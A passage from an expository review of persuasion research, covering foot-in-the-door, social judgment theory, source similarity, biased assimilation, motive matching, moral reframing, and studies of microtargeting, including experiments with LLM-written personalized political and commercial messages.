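Ruth might also use commitment by asking Daniel for something small before asking for something big. Freedman and Fraser reported two experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" technique in 1966. In the first, they telephoned housewives in California and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. When the first caller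 only described the organisation, 28% agreed to the visit, so familiarity explained little of the difference.

In the second experiment, researchers asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Signing a petition to keep California beautiful also raised the figure, to about 47%, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving and a different person made the second request.

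The petition result doesn't fit the idea that people only want to be consistent on a particular issue. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees to a small request starts to see himself as the kind of person who does such things. Similarly, in the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, and they can do this without feeling any discomfort. Signing last year's petition might therefore make Daniel see himself as someone who cares about road safety.

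The effect is usually much smaller than in these two experiments. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled the later studies and found a weak effect on average, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the wrong direction. Freedman and Fraser also measured what people agreed to do, and people can agree to a request without being persuaded. Daniel could put up a sign because he finds it awkward to refuse, and still think the speed limit is a bad idea.

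### How far a claim can be from the listener's view

A persuader also has to decide how much to ask for. According to social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, listeners compare a new claim with their present view and the range of other views they would tolerate. The latitude of acceptance contains the positions a person finds acceptable, and the latitude of rejection contains those they find objectionable. Between them is the latitude of noncommitment, which contains positions on which the person has no firm opinion.

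Suppose the speed limit on a street is 30 miles per hour. Daniel wants to keep it, could live with 25, has no strong feelings about 20, and thinks anything below 15 is ridiculous. If Ruth asks for 28, he will hear this as more or less what he already thinks, an error called assimilation. If she asks for 5, he will think her more extreme than she is, an error called contrast, and he may hold his own view more firmly. The theory predicts that she will move him most by asking for something around 20. People who care deeply about an issue usually reject a wider range of positions (their "latitude of rejection"), so a persuader has fewer positions that might move them.

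The peak in the middle makes sense if the change in opinion equals the distance to the claim multiplied by the share of that distance the listener will move. Suppose Daniel favours 30 miles per hour and would go 60% of the way towards 25, 50% of the way towards 20 and 10% of the way towards 10. He would then move by 3, 5 and 2 miles per hour. He resists the request for 25 least because it fits his view best, but it leaves him little distance to move. A claim that fitted his existing opinion perfectly couldn't change it. Fitting the reasons for a claim to the listener's beliefs is therefore more useful than fitting the claim itself.

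Bochner and Insko tested the prediction in 1966 with messages about sleep. Each student read a message recommending a whole number of hours a night, from 8 down to 0. Half the students thought it came from a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and half from the director of a YMCA, a community centre. The YMCA director changed opinions most when he recommended 3 hours, and the Nobel laureate when he recommended 1. For someone who believes in 8 hours, these are gaps of 5 and 7 hours. The most effective claim was therefore far from the students' own view, and farther when the speaker was more credible.

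The decline at the far end is less certain. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, points out that the laureate's results showed a significant linear trend but no significant curve, and that the drop at 0 hours did not appear to be significant. Earlier results had also conflicted. Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found a curve in 1957, while Zimbardo found in 1960 that students changed their opinions most when a close friend disagreed with them most.

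Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith argued in 1963 that a listener who disagrees with a speaker can either change his own mind or think less of the speaker, and that the second is harder when the speaker is a close friend or a great authority. In their experiment, the highly credible source became more effective as the gap between its position and the listener's grew from small to moderate, and did not become significantly less effective when the gap was extreme. The moderately credible source was most effective when the gap was moderate. Their explanation is similar to Osgood and Tannenbaum's correction for disbelief, except that the listener doubts the speaker's judgement instead of doubting that she said it.

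Distance from the listener's own view is easy to confuse with surprise. Someone who believes people need 8 hours of sleep probably also expects a scientist to recommend about 8, so a recommendation of 2 hours is both far from his view and unexpected. Surprise can make a speaker more persuasive. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving law enforcement more power, against his own interest, than when he argued for less. Listeners had good reason to respond this way, because self-interest couldn't explain his argument. To test whether surprise accounted for the whole effect of distance, Nemecek had 183 students at a small college read messages that varied the two separately. He found that distance still mattered when surprise was held constant.

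### Similar speakers

People tend to like others who resemble them. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner pooled 313 studies in 2008 and found that attraction had a correlation of .47 with actual similarity and .39 with perceived similarity. Actual similarity mattered much more in laboratory encounters with strangers than in existing relationships, where it had no significant effect. A persuader whom the listener has just met may therefore gain more from mentioning what they have in common than an old friend would.

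Similarity can raise trust for good reasons as well. Ruth has a child at the same school, so her interests overlap with Daniel's and she is less likely to recommend something that would hurt him. But people sometimes trust a speaker merely because she supports the same football team.

Brock (1965) tested similarity on real customers in the paint department of a shop. After a customer had chosen a paint, the salesman recommended a different one at a higher or lower price. He said he had recently used this paint, either on a job about the same size as the customer's or on one that took twenty times as much paint. The larger job made him sound more experienced, yet customers more often followed his advice when his job resembled theirs. A customer with one bedroom to paint may have thought that experience of a small job was more relevant. If so, similarity worked as a sign of useful knowledge,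 and the experiment doesn't show that a similarity unrelated to paint would have helped.

Berscheid (1966) made a speaker resemble the listener in values that either did or didn't bear on the topic, and found that relevant similarity had more influence on opinion. Goethals and Nelson (1973) found a case where similarity is a disadvantage. They asked students either which of two applicants they would like better or which would do better academically, and then told them that someone else agreed. Agreement from a similar person increased students' confidence more when the question was about liking, but agreement from a dissimilar person increased it more when the question was about academic success. This makes sense because two people who are alike may make the same mistake, so agreement from someone with a different outlook is more independent evidence. Daniel could sensibly trust a similar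 neighbour about whether he would enjoy a quieter street and a traffic engineer about whether the limit would make it quieter.

Expertise usually has a larger effect than similarity. Wilson and Sherrell (1993) reviewed experiments that varied the source of a message and found that expertise had the greatest influence. It explained an average of 16% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 9% for source characteristics in general. They averaged only the significant results, so both figures are too high, but the comparison is still informative. Durantini and colleagues (2006) compared people who delivered HIV-prevention programmes. Experts changed behaviour more than lay members of the community did, but similarity in background and behaviour also helped, and groups with little social power were especially sensitive to who was speaking. These programmes suggest that it is worth choosing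 speakers who are both expert and similar to the listener.

How much the speaker matters also depends on how hard the listener is thinking. In experiments by Chaiken (1980), a likeable speaker was more persuasive than an unlikeable one when the issue had few consequences for the listener. When people expected to discuss the issue later, the number of arguments mattered more and the speaker's likeability less. Chaiken used the term "heuristic" processing for judging quickly by a simple rule, such as "people I like are usually right". So Ruth's charm should help her most with neighbours who rarely use the street. Daniel drives down it every day and is likely to look harder at her reasons.

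### Resistance to unwelcome evidence

In all these theories, a listener can protect an attitude by rejecting the message or the speaker. Lord, Ross and Lepper published the classic demonstration in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They swapped the studies' methods for half the students, so that each research design supported deterrence for some and contradicted it for others. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted. This tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes its conclusion is called biased assimilation. Both groups also reported that reading the studies had strengthened their original view.

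Because the experimenters swapped the methods, the quality of the studies can't explain the difference in ratings. But the bias isn't necessarily irrational. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder should be more suspicious of a study that finds otherwise, just as they would be of a thermometer showing 50°C in winter. If the students made an error, they were too sure beforehand or discounted the study too heavily, and the experiment can't show whether they did either.

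It also can't show a backfire effect, in which a message moves someone away from the position it supports. Suppose supporters of the death penalty move 6 points towards it after reading the study in its favour and 3 points away after reading the study against it, while opponents move 3 points towards it and then 6 points away. Supporters end 3 points higher and opponents 3 points lower, so the gap between them grows by 6 points, even though each study moved both groups towards its conclusion. To test for backfire, researchers need to give some people evidence on one side only and compare them with people who received none.

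The polarization is also in doubt, because Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the students' own reports of how much their views had changed. In a similar experiment in 1993, Miller and colleagues found that some students reported becoming more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after gave little sign of it. People may say their view has become stronger when they only mean that they still hold it.

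The US Army ran an experiment in 1945 to compare one-sided and two-sided messages, and its results also show how listeners' existing beliefs can affect persuasion. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield played soldiers a radio programme arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two more years, while a control group heard nothing. After a one-sided version, the net share of men who lengthened their estimate was 52% among those who already expected a long war and 36% among those who expected a short one. When the programme also mentioned American advantages, the figures were 23% and 48%. Both versions moved both groups towards expecting a longer war, but the men's prior beliefs affected how far they moved and which version worked better. A persuader might therefore benefit from knowing what the audience already believes.

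The idea that evidence can backfire became popular again in 2010, when Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. Wood and Porter (2019) then tested for the effect with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues. Participants read a politician's misleading statement, and a randomly chosen group also read a correction. None of the corrections backfired, and on average they made people's beliefs more accurate, even when they contradicted a politician on the participant's own side.

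Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, based on a series of randomised experiments, that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. If supporters rate a policy at 80 and opponents rate it at 30, a message might move them to 84 and 34. In one of his studies, newspaper opinion pieces persuaded both Democrats and Republicans, and according to Yale Alumni Magazine, the changes lasted at least 30 days, though they weakened slightly.

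This parallel movement is a problem for the consistency theories. If people mainly wanted their attitudes to agree, opponents of a policy should resist a message in its favour more than supporters do. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tests liking for a leader directly against arguments, using 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. American partisans read arguments against the position of their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Knowing the leader's position did not noticeably reduce the effect of the arguments. That position can still influence people separately, so Daniel could take account of both what Ruth thinks and why.

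Parallel movement doesn't show that fit is useless, either. Under the probability formula, an argument moves two groups equally if they are equally sure of its premise, and Democrats and Republicans may well agree on the premises of many opinion pieces while disagreeing about the conclusion. The averages could also hide a few individuals who moved the wrong way, because nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the message. Unlike the participants, who read what the researchers gave them, people at home can stop reading.

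If both sides always move by the same amount in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same. In a conversation with Druckman about Coppock's book, Mutz asks how this parallel persuasion could ever produce a consensus. It could on a yes-or-no question, even with the gap unchanged, because a move from 45 to 55 takes someone across the middle.

The tone of a debate may affect how well evidence persuades. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, ran two survey experiments and found that partisans accepted unwelcome as well as welcome information when nothing in the setting provoked them emotionally. In hostile settings, they were less willing to be persuaded by unwelcome information. Ruth's friendliness could therefore help her even if Daniel doesn't treat it as a reason to agree, because he is more likely to consider her evidence if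 he isn't angry with her.

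## Experiments that match human-written messages to motives and values

Even a friendly speaker with good evidence can give reasons that don't matter to the listener. Suppose three of Ruth's neighbours oppose the lower speed limit. One drives to work and doesn't want to lose time. Another belongs to a motoring club whose members all hate speed limits, and he would feel awkward disagreeing with them. The third thinks the council has no business telling adults how to drive. If Ruth shows that the limit would add only 40 seconds to a journey, she gives the first neighbour a reason to change his mind, but she probably won't persuade the other two.

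The functional theory of attitudes, which Daniel Katz and other psychologists developed in the 1950s, holds that an attitude serves a purpose for the person who has it and that a persuader has to address that purpose. Early versions of the theory listed five purposes: an attitude can help people get what they want, get along with others, express their values, make sense of the world or protect their self-esteem. In 1985 Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono applied the theory to a personality trait called self-monitoring. People high in this trait care a lot about their relationships and respond better to appeals to social norms, while people low in it respond better to claims about a product's quality.

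Fishbein's formula, which multiplies the value of each consequence by its likelihood, shows one way a motive can change a message's effect. Suppose Ruth makes three residents each 0.3 more confident that the limit would raise house prices. A resident who is about to sell rates higher prices at +3, so his attitude rises by 0.9. An owner who never intends to move rates them at 0, so his attitude stays the same. A tenant who expects a higher rent rates them at −2, so his attitude falls by 0.6, even though he believed Ruth. The same message is a match for the seller, a non-match for the owner and an active mismatch for the tenant.

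Functional theory also covers the motoring club member, who is worried about what would happen to him if he changed his mind rather than about what the limit would do. Ruth might persuade him by mentioning that two people from the club have already signed her petition.

### The average effect of matching

The 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experiments, with 206,482 people in total, on matching messages to motives. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to read either a matched message or another message arguing for the same thing. Matched messages were more persuasive by an average of r = .20 (95% interval .18 to .22), or about 10 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. This is the extra effect of matching, so the total effect of a matched message could be larger.

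An r of .20 is high for a choice about how to write a message. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The average effect for a typical choice was about .10. According to Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, matching a message to someone's age or beliefs about health tends to produce average effects below .10.

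The effects vary a lot around the average, though. For matching to motives, the 95% prediction interval, which shows where the result of a single new experiment would probably fall, runs from −.38 to .66. A negative value means that the matched message persuaded people less than the other one did. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as the statistical model assumes, about a quarter of them are negative. A campaign therefore can't assume that its matched message will work and should test it first.

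Very little of this evidence is about lasting change. The meta-analysis includes 2,194 measurements of attitudes on the same day as the message, only nine from one to six months later, and none after that. The average effect on attitudes was .21. For behaviour that people later reported, it was .08, but many of those experiments tried to get people to stop smoking, which is hard whatever the message. Where researchers observed behaviour directly, the average was .18.

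The meta-analysis found little sign that journals had inflated the average by preferring positive results, and unpublished dissertations gave similar results to published articles. But smaller studies tended to find slightly larger effects, very few studies were preregistered, and many results from one type of analysis were only just significant. Similar evidence supported the effect of choice in induced-compliance experiments until 39 laboratories failed to reproduce it, and matching to motives has not yet been tested on that scale.

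#### How the researchers knew the motive

In many of these experiments, the researchers did not need to find out anything about the reader. Some created the motive, for example by giving people a task that made them think about safety before they read a message about it. Others matched the message to the reason most people buy a product, such as usefulness for an air conditioner or social reasons for a greeting card.

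The average was .22 when researchers created or varied the motive, .17 when they measured it with a questionnaire, and .14 when they inferred it from something like nationality. The last two figures are the relevant ones for persuaders who cannot create or change their listeners' motives.

Measuring a person's motive should work better than guessing it from their group, since many Americans, for instance, care more about their community than about individual independence. Experiments that measured the motive did find a larger effect than those that guessed it (.17 versus .14), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways. The few researchers who tried both methods in the same experiment tended to find that measurement worked better.

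### The harm that mismatched messages do

The estimated benefit of matching also depends on which message the matched one is compared with. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was .30 when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives, .19 when it was unrelated to them, and .17 when it was generic. These are differences of about 16, 10 and 9 points on the same 0–100 scale. The .30 average was significantly larger than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

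A generic message can do well because its writer usually has the average reader in mind. If 90% of an audience values independence, a single message about independence will already match nearly everyone.

Some experimenters described their comparison message too vaguely for Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues to tell whether it conflicted with the readers' motives. Those comparisons averaged .28, close to the figure for conflicting messages, so many of them may have involved a conflict too.

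To separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch, researchers need to include a neutral message in the same experiment. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) did this twice in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*

In the first experiment, 689 American adults rated how important six motives for volunteering were to them, such as advancing their career, acting on their values or learning something. They then imagined visiting a recycling plant that wanted volunteers and read about the drawbacks of volunteering there. The neutral version listed general drawbacks, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour. Each of the other six versions suggested that the work might not satisfy one of the motives. For example, in the version aimed at people who wanted to learn, the supervisor might give volunteers inaccurate information.

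On a seven-point scale, the average attitude towards volunteering was 5.52 after the neutral version, 4.67 after a version whose drawback threatened one of the reader's less important motives, and 4.23 after one that threatened an important motive. Part of the drop from 5.52 may have nothing to do with motives, because almost anyone would mind an unreliable supervisor. The difference between 4.67 and 4.23 is better evidence that motives matter. It doesn't seem to depend on some versions being worse than others, because when the researchers looked at each version separately, people with the stronger motive reacted worse in 32 of 36 comparisons.

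The second experiment was preregistered and tested matches as well as mismatches. In 2020, 1,101 Americans from across the political spectrum read an advertisement for an invented charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version offered services such as education to people with criminal records, the conservative version set up neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral version held meetings with community leaders. The liberal and conservative versions also described the charity's goals in openly political terms.

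The published regression results give the difference each political version made to people's attitudes towards the charity, compared with the neutral version. The figures below are in standard deviations, for readers who scored 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative):

| Reader | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate liberal (2) | +0.07 | −1.05 |
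| Centrist (4) | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Moderate conservative (6) | −0.60 | +0.07 |

Moderate liberals liked the charity 1.12 standard deviations more after the liberal version than after the conservative one. Compared with the neutral version, the liberal version raised their liking by only 0.07, while the conservative version lowered it by 1.05. Without the neutral version, the whole difference would have looked like a benefit of matching. Many published "matching effects" may also come partly from the harm done by mismatched messages, since most experimenters did not include a neutral message.

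The results for centrists complicate this explanation. Neither political version should have conflicted much with their values, but both did worse with them than the neutral version. The regression fits a straight line for each version, so the results for a moderate liberal and a moderate conservative must lie equally far from the centrist's, on opposite sides. The harm exceeds the benefit only because both political versions did worse with centrists. Perhaps a crime charity that takes a political side puts off people of all views. The experiment had only one advertisement of each kind, so the two political ones may also have been worse advertisements than the neutral one.

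A campaign in this situation would need to know its readers very well. If it sends the liberal version to a reader it thinks is a moderate liberal, it gains 0.07 when it is right and loses 0.60 when the reader is actually a moderate conservative. It would have to be right about 90% of the time to do better than sending everyone the neutral version. For the conservative version, the figure is 94%.

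Avoiding a mismatch still helps if the persuader would otherwise have sent a mismatched message. For instance, campaigners often argue for climate policy in liberal terms, so conservatives may respond much better to a different argument, or at least to one without political framing.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the moral values of people who oppose it. Ruth might tell the neighbour who dislikes council interference that drivers from elsewhere are taking away his freedom to use his own street. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) gives the example of appealing to family values and national cohesion to persuade American conservatives to support same-sex marriage.

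Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives tend to put more weight on the other three. In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested an environmental message that appealed to purity by describing pollution as contamination that people need to clean up. After reading it, conservatives favoured environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

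Voelkel and Feinberg also found that people supported a political candidate less after reading criticism based on their own moral values. Kaplan and colleagues found that reframed videos about wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic weakened American conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. In a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, persuaders talked with people about abortion and adapted their arguments to the values each person had expressed. These conversations made people more favourable to abortion rights.

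But several experiments have found little or no effect. Day and colleagues found that reframing worked when it appealed to traditionally conservative values but not when it appealed to liberal ones. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list four more papers with disappointing results, including one by Luttrell and Trentadue from 2024. Feinberg and Willer suggest that some of the failed messages didn't provoke the right moral emotions or didn't sound right to their readers. That may be true, but such explanations are too easy to give after a message has failed. A fair test would have people rate the messages on these qualities before anyone knows which ones persuade.

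The 2025 paper by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues offers another reason for the mixed results. Liberals and conservatives share many moral values and differ mainly in how much weight they give them. A conservative probably doesn't object to fairness, so a mismatched message that appeals to it may persuade him nearly as well as a matched one. In some experiments by Kidwell and colleagues, mismatched messages even did better than neutral ones.

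#### Why people rarely use it

People seldom think of moral reframing on their own. In 2015 Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and conservatives to write one that would persuade liberals to support making English the official language. Fewer than 10% appealed to their opponents' values.

They recognised a reframed argument more often when they saw one. In a follow-up with 171 liberals and 105 conservatives, 64% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives thought the reframed argument would be more effective. Of these, 80% of the liberals and 94% of the conservatives said they would use it, or about half of all the liberals and 80% of all the conservatives.

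Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla looked at why some people refuse to argue from their audience's values. They asked 249 American liberals to choose a message that would make a conservative audience more supportive of environmental action, and 73% chose the one with conservative values, mostly because they expected it to work. Those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. On the whole, participants felt that using the liberal message would be more authentic, whichever one they had picked. Ruth may have the same worry if she argues from house prices she doesn't care about, even if she is open about it.

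#### Measured and presumed values

A persuader who reframes an argument for "conservatives" is guessing what a particular conservative values. In three experiments on climate change with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026, *Red, blue, and morally alike*) measured each participant's most important moral value and compared messages that appealed to it with messages based on a wrong assumption about it.

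Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Across the political spectrum, messages that appealed to a person's top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about climate change and support for climate policies. Messages based on wrong assumptions about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An appeal to purity may therefore be a bad choice for most conservatives, even if conservatives on average care about purity more than liberals do, because it isn't the top value for most of them.

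The finding also reduces the need for personal data. If most people on both sides care most about compassion, a campaign can match most of them by sending everyone a message about compassion. It needs to measure people's values only to match the minority with a different top value, and the benefit of matching each of them is likely to be modest.

### Personality-matched advertising on Facebook

Most of the experiments so far asked volunteers to read a message and answer questions about it. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published a much larger study of how people respond to real advertisements. They predicted Facebook users' personalities from their online activity and wrote advertisements to suit people with different levels of extraversion or openness to experience. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, the campaigns reached more than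 3.5 million people, and matching the advertisements to personality affected what people bought. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) reports that users were also more likely to click on advertisements that suited their predicted personality.

Critics objected that the study was not a randomised experiment. Matz and colleagues chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook decided who in that audience saw it. The platform shows advertisements to the people it predicts will respond, and the same person could see both the extraverted and the introverted version.

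Suppose an advertiser sends a party-themed advertisement and a quiet one to the same audience of extraverts. Facebook might show the first to the keenest party-goers and the second to a less enthusiastic group. The party advertisement would then get more clicks even if each person were equally likely to click on either. A larger audience doesn't remove this bias, because the platform uses an advertisement's content to choose its viewers.

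Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's system was extremely unlikely to explain the same pattern in several studies with different methods. The better advertisement depended on the audience's personality, so the platform would have had to favour the matching advertisement for each type of person. This is a reasonable defence against the idea that Facebook showed one advertisement to more receptive people, but it is less convincing if the platform was itself matching content to people, because that could produce the same pattern.

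They also encouraged researchers to repeat the work with Facebook's newer A/B tests, in which the platform divides users between two advertisements. But according to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), these tests don't solve the problem either, because platforms still choose which users see each advertisement based on its content. To isolate the effect of the message, researchers would need to control who sees it.

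Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the Facebook study out of their meta-analysis because the numbers of people who saw each version were too uneven for random assignment, and because the study was so large that it could have had a disproportionate effect on the results. The average experiment in the meta-analysis had 293 people. Including this study and one other from social media would have raised the average to 40,655.

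Studies with more control over who sees what provide some support for personality matching. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared political advertisements that did or didn't suit the reader's personality, with and without a pop-up warning about targeting. In three studies, the warnings did not remove the advantage of the targeted advertisements. This is relevant to Breakey's "sunlight test", which is whether a method still works when the listener understands it. Personality matching seems to work despite at least a brief warning, though a pop-up may not help people understand the method very well.

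### What political microtargeting adds

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose or write political messages for them. To find out whether it is worthwhile, researchers have to compare targeted messages with the best single message a campaign could send to everybody. A targeted message may beat a randomly chosen one only because the campaign tested its messages and picked a good one.

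Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, made this comparison using advertisements about US policies. They tested which advertisements worked best on which kinds of people, then used the results to choose one for each new participant. In their first experiment, the targeted advertisements were around 70% more persuasive than the best single one. This can still be a small gain in absolute terms. If the best single advertisement moves opinion by 3 points, targeting adds about 2.

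The benefit also varied greatly between the two policies the researchers studied. It was smaller in a second experiment, where they used targeting to choose which policy to discuss with each person. Endres had more success with targeting by issue. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) describes his research, in which messages on specific issues increased support for the candidate who sent them and reduced support for the opponent. The benefit of choosing an issue for each voter may depend on whether the campaign wants to change opinions about a policy or win votes for a candidate.

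Targeting people by several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting them by one. This is why David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." A campaign can target its audience by sending one advertisement to Democrats and another to Republicans, without detailed personal profiles.

In the meta-analysis, by contrast, messages matched to more characteristics were more effective than messages matched to fewer, by an average of r = .16 in experiments that directly compared the two. The researchers in those experiments usually wrote new content to fit each characteristic, while Tappin and colleagues chose from a fixed set of advertisements. If none of the advertisements works especially well on young conservatives who care about fairness, knowing that someone belongs to that group doesn't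 help in choosing one.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes from the wider evidence that microtargeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message, a more sceptical view than the 70% figure suggests. Coppock's research would lead us to expect this. If a good argument moves Democrats and Republicans by about the same amount, the best advertisement for one group will usually be the best for the other, so there is little to gain from targeting them separately.

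Even when groups respond differently, a campaign may struggle to discover how. Suppose it divides voters by two parties, four age groups and five moral values, which makes 40 groups, and wants to test ten advertisements. With 10,000 people in the test, only 25 from each group would see each advertisement. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, each of the 400 averages has a standard error of 5 points, which is larger than the effect of many advertisements. The campaign would often pick the wrong advertisement for a group by chance. Statistical methods can reduce this error by combining information from similar groups, but the more a campaign relies on those similarities, the less it treats each group as different.

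## Experiments with single AI-written messages fitted to the reader

A campaign that chooses from ten advertisements may have none that suits a young conservative who cares about fairness. A large language model can write a message for that one person in a few seconds. But the campaign still needs to know what persuades such a person, and the model's answer is only a guess based on its training.

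Most experiments with single AI-written messages follow the same steps. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model could persuade people to support lower speed limits. They ask each participant for personal details, such as age, occupation and political party, or give them a personality questionnaire. A program inserts the answers into a prompt that asks the model for a short argument. The participant reads the argument and answers some questions, and the researchers compare these answers with those of people randomly assigned to read something else.

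An experiment may compare the personalized message with a generic one, one mismatched to the reader, or one written by a person. Only the comparison with a generic message from the same model shows how much personalization adds. The comparison with a human-written message also includes the effect of any other differences between the model's writing and a person's.

What researchers ask people also matters. Some ask how persuasive the message is, while others ask what people now think about the issue. Daniel might call an argument very persuasive and still oppose the limit.

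### Early results with personality traits

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Sandra Matz had led the Facebook study of personality-matched advertising, and her group tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT could write the copy. The prompts were very short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

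In the first study, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements, one for each end of a personality trait, and marked on a scale which they found more effective. People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extraverted advertisement. The figure was 0.36 for openness to experience and 0.29 for conscientiousness, but agreeableness had no significant effect. Across all the studies, which also covered sneakers, exercise and climate policy, 30 of 33 effects went in the predicted direction and 20 were significant.

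Most of these results compare a matched message with a mismatched one. An extravert can prefer the livelier of two iPhone advertisements without wanting an iPhone any more. In a preregistered study, 320 people each saw just one iPhone advertisement and one speech about climate change. They rated matched messages as more effective, but they weren't willing to pay or donate significantly more after reading them.

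Only the last study included generic advertisements. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. After their first Rome advertisement, participants who had seen a personalized one said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who had seen a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000 (95% interval roughly $5 to $230). When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the difference was $58. For the sneakers, neither comparison showed a significant difference in what people would pay.

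The Rome result is some evidence that personalization helped, but the gain may not come entirely from fit. The three personalized examples that Matz and colleagues print are all longer than the generic one. To find out whether fit or richer writing raised the price, they would have needed to show some people an advertisement written for somebody else's personality.

In another of their studies, with 471 people, some participants learned that an AI had written the advertisements, and others also learned that it had aimed them at particular personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed the effect of matching, which agrees with Carrella and colleagues' findings on pop-up warnings.

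Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people in Britain rated the persuasiveness of ten of GPT-3's advertisements from 1 to 5, and about 800 others rated ten of ChatGPT's. Each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advertisement lowered ratings of ChatGPT's advertisements by 0.03 points. For GPT-3's, the drop was 0.01 points and not significant. Ratings of the original advertisements fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points, but these advertisements covered different subjects, so readers may have been responding partly to the subject.

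Simchon and colleagues point out that small effects can matter in a close election. They estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. However, they count anyone who rated the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded. Nobody reported a change in their own political views, and the study had no generic version of the advertisement for comparison.

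### A null result for political microtargeting

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured people's own views and included every comparison except one with a human writer. Its 8,587 American participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. For most of them, GPT-4 received one to nine of these attributes and wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. The researchers told it to use the details to choose its arguments, tone and style without mentioning them. Other participants read a generic argument or one that GPT-4 had written from false details, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

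The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in points relative to the control group:

| Issue | Generic | Correct details | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the personalized messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, though this difference was not significant (p = .226). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so the result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 3 points but compatible with a gain of half a point. On China and NATO, the personalized messages did significantly worse. Neither the number of attributes given to GPT-4 nor the choice of attribute made a significant difference.

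One explanation is that the best case for a policy depends little on the reader, so a model that tailors its arguments to, for example, a 60-year-old Methodist may leave out better ones. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately or as stereotypes. The personalization was also subtle. People who read a message based on their own details were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic message to say it would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to them.

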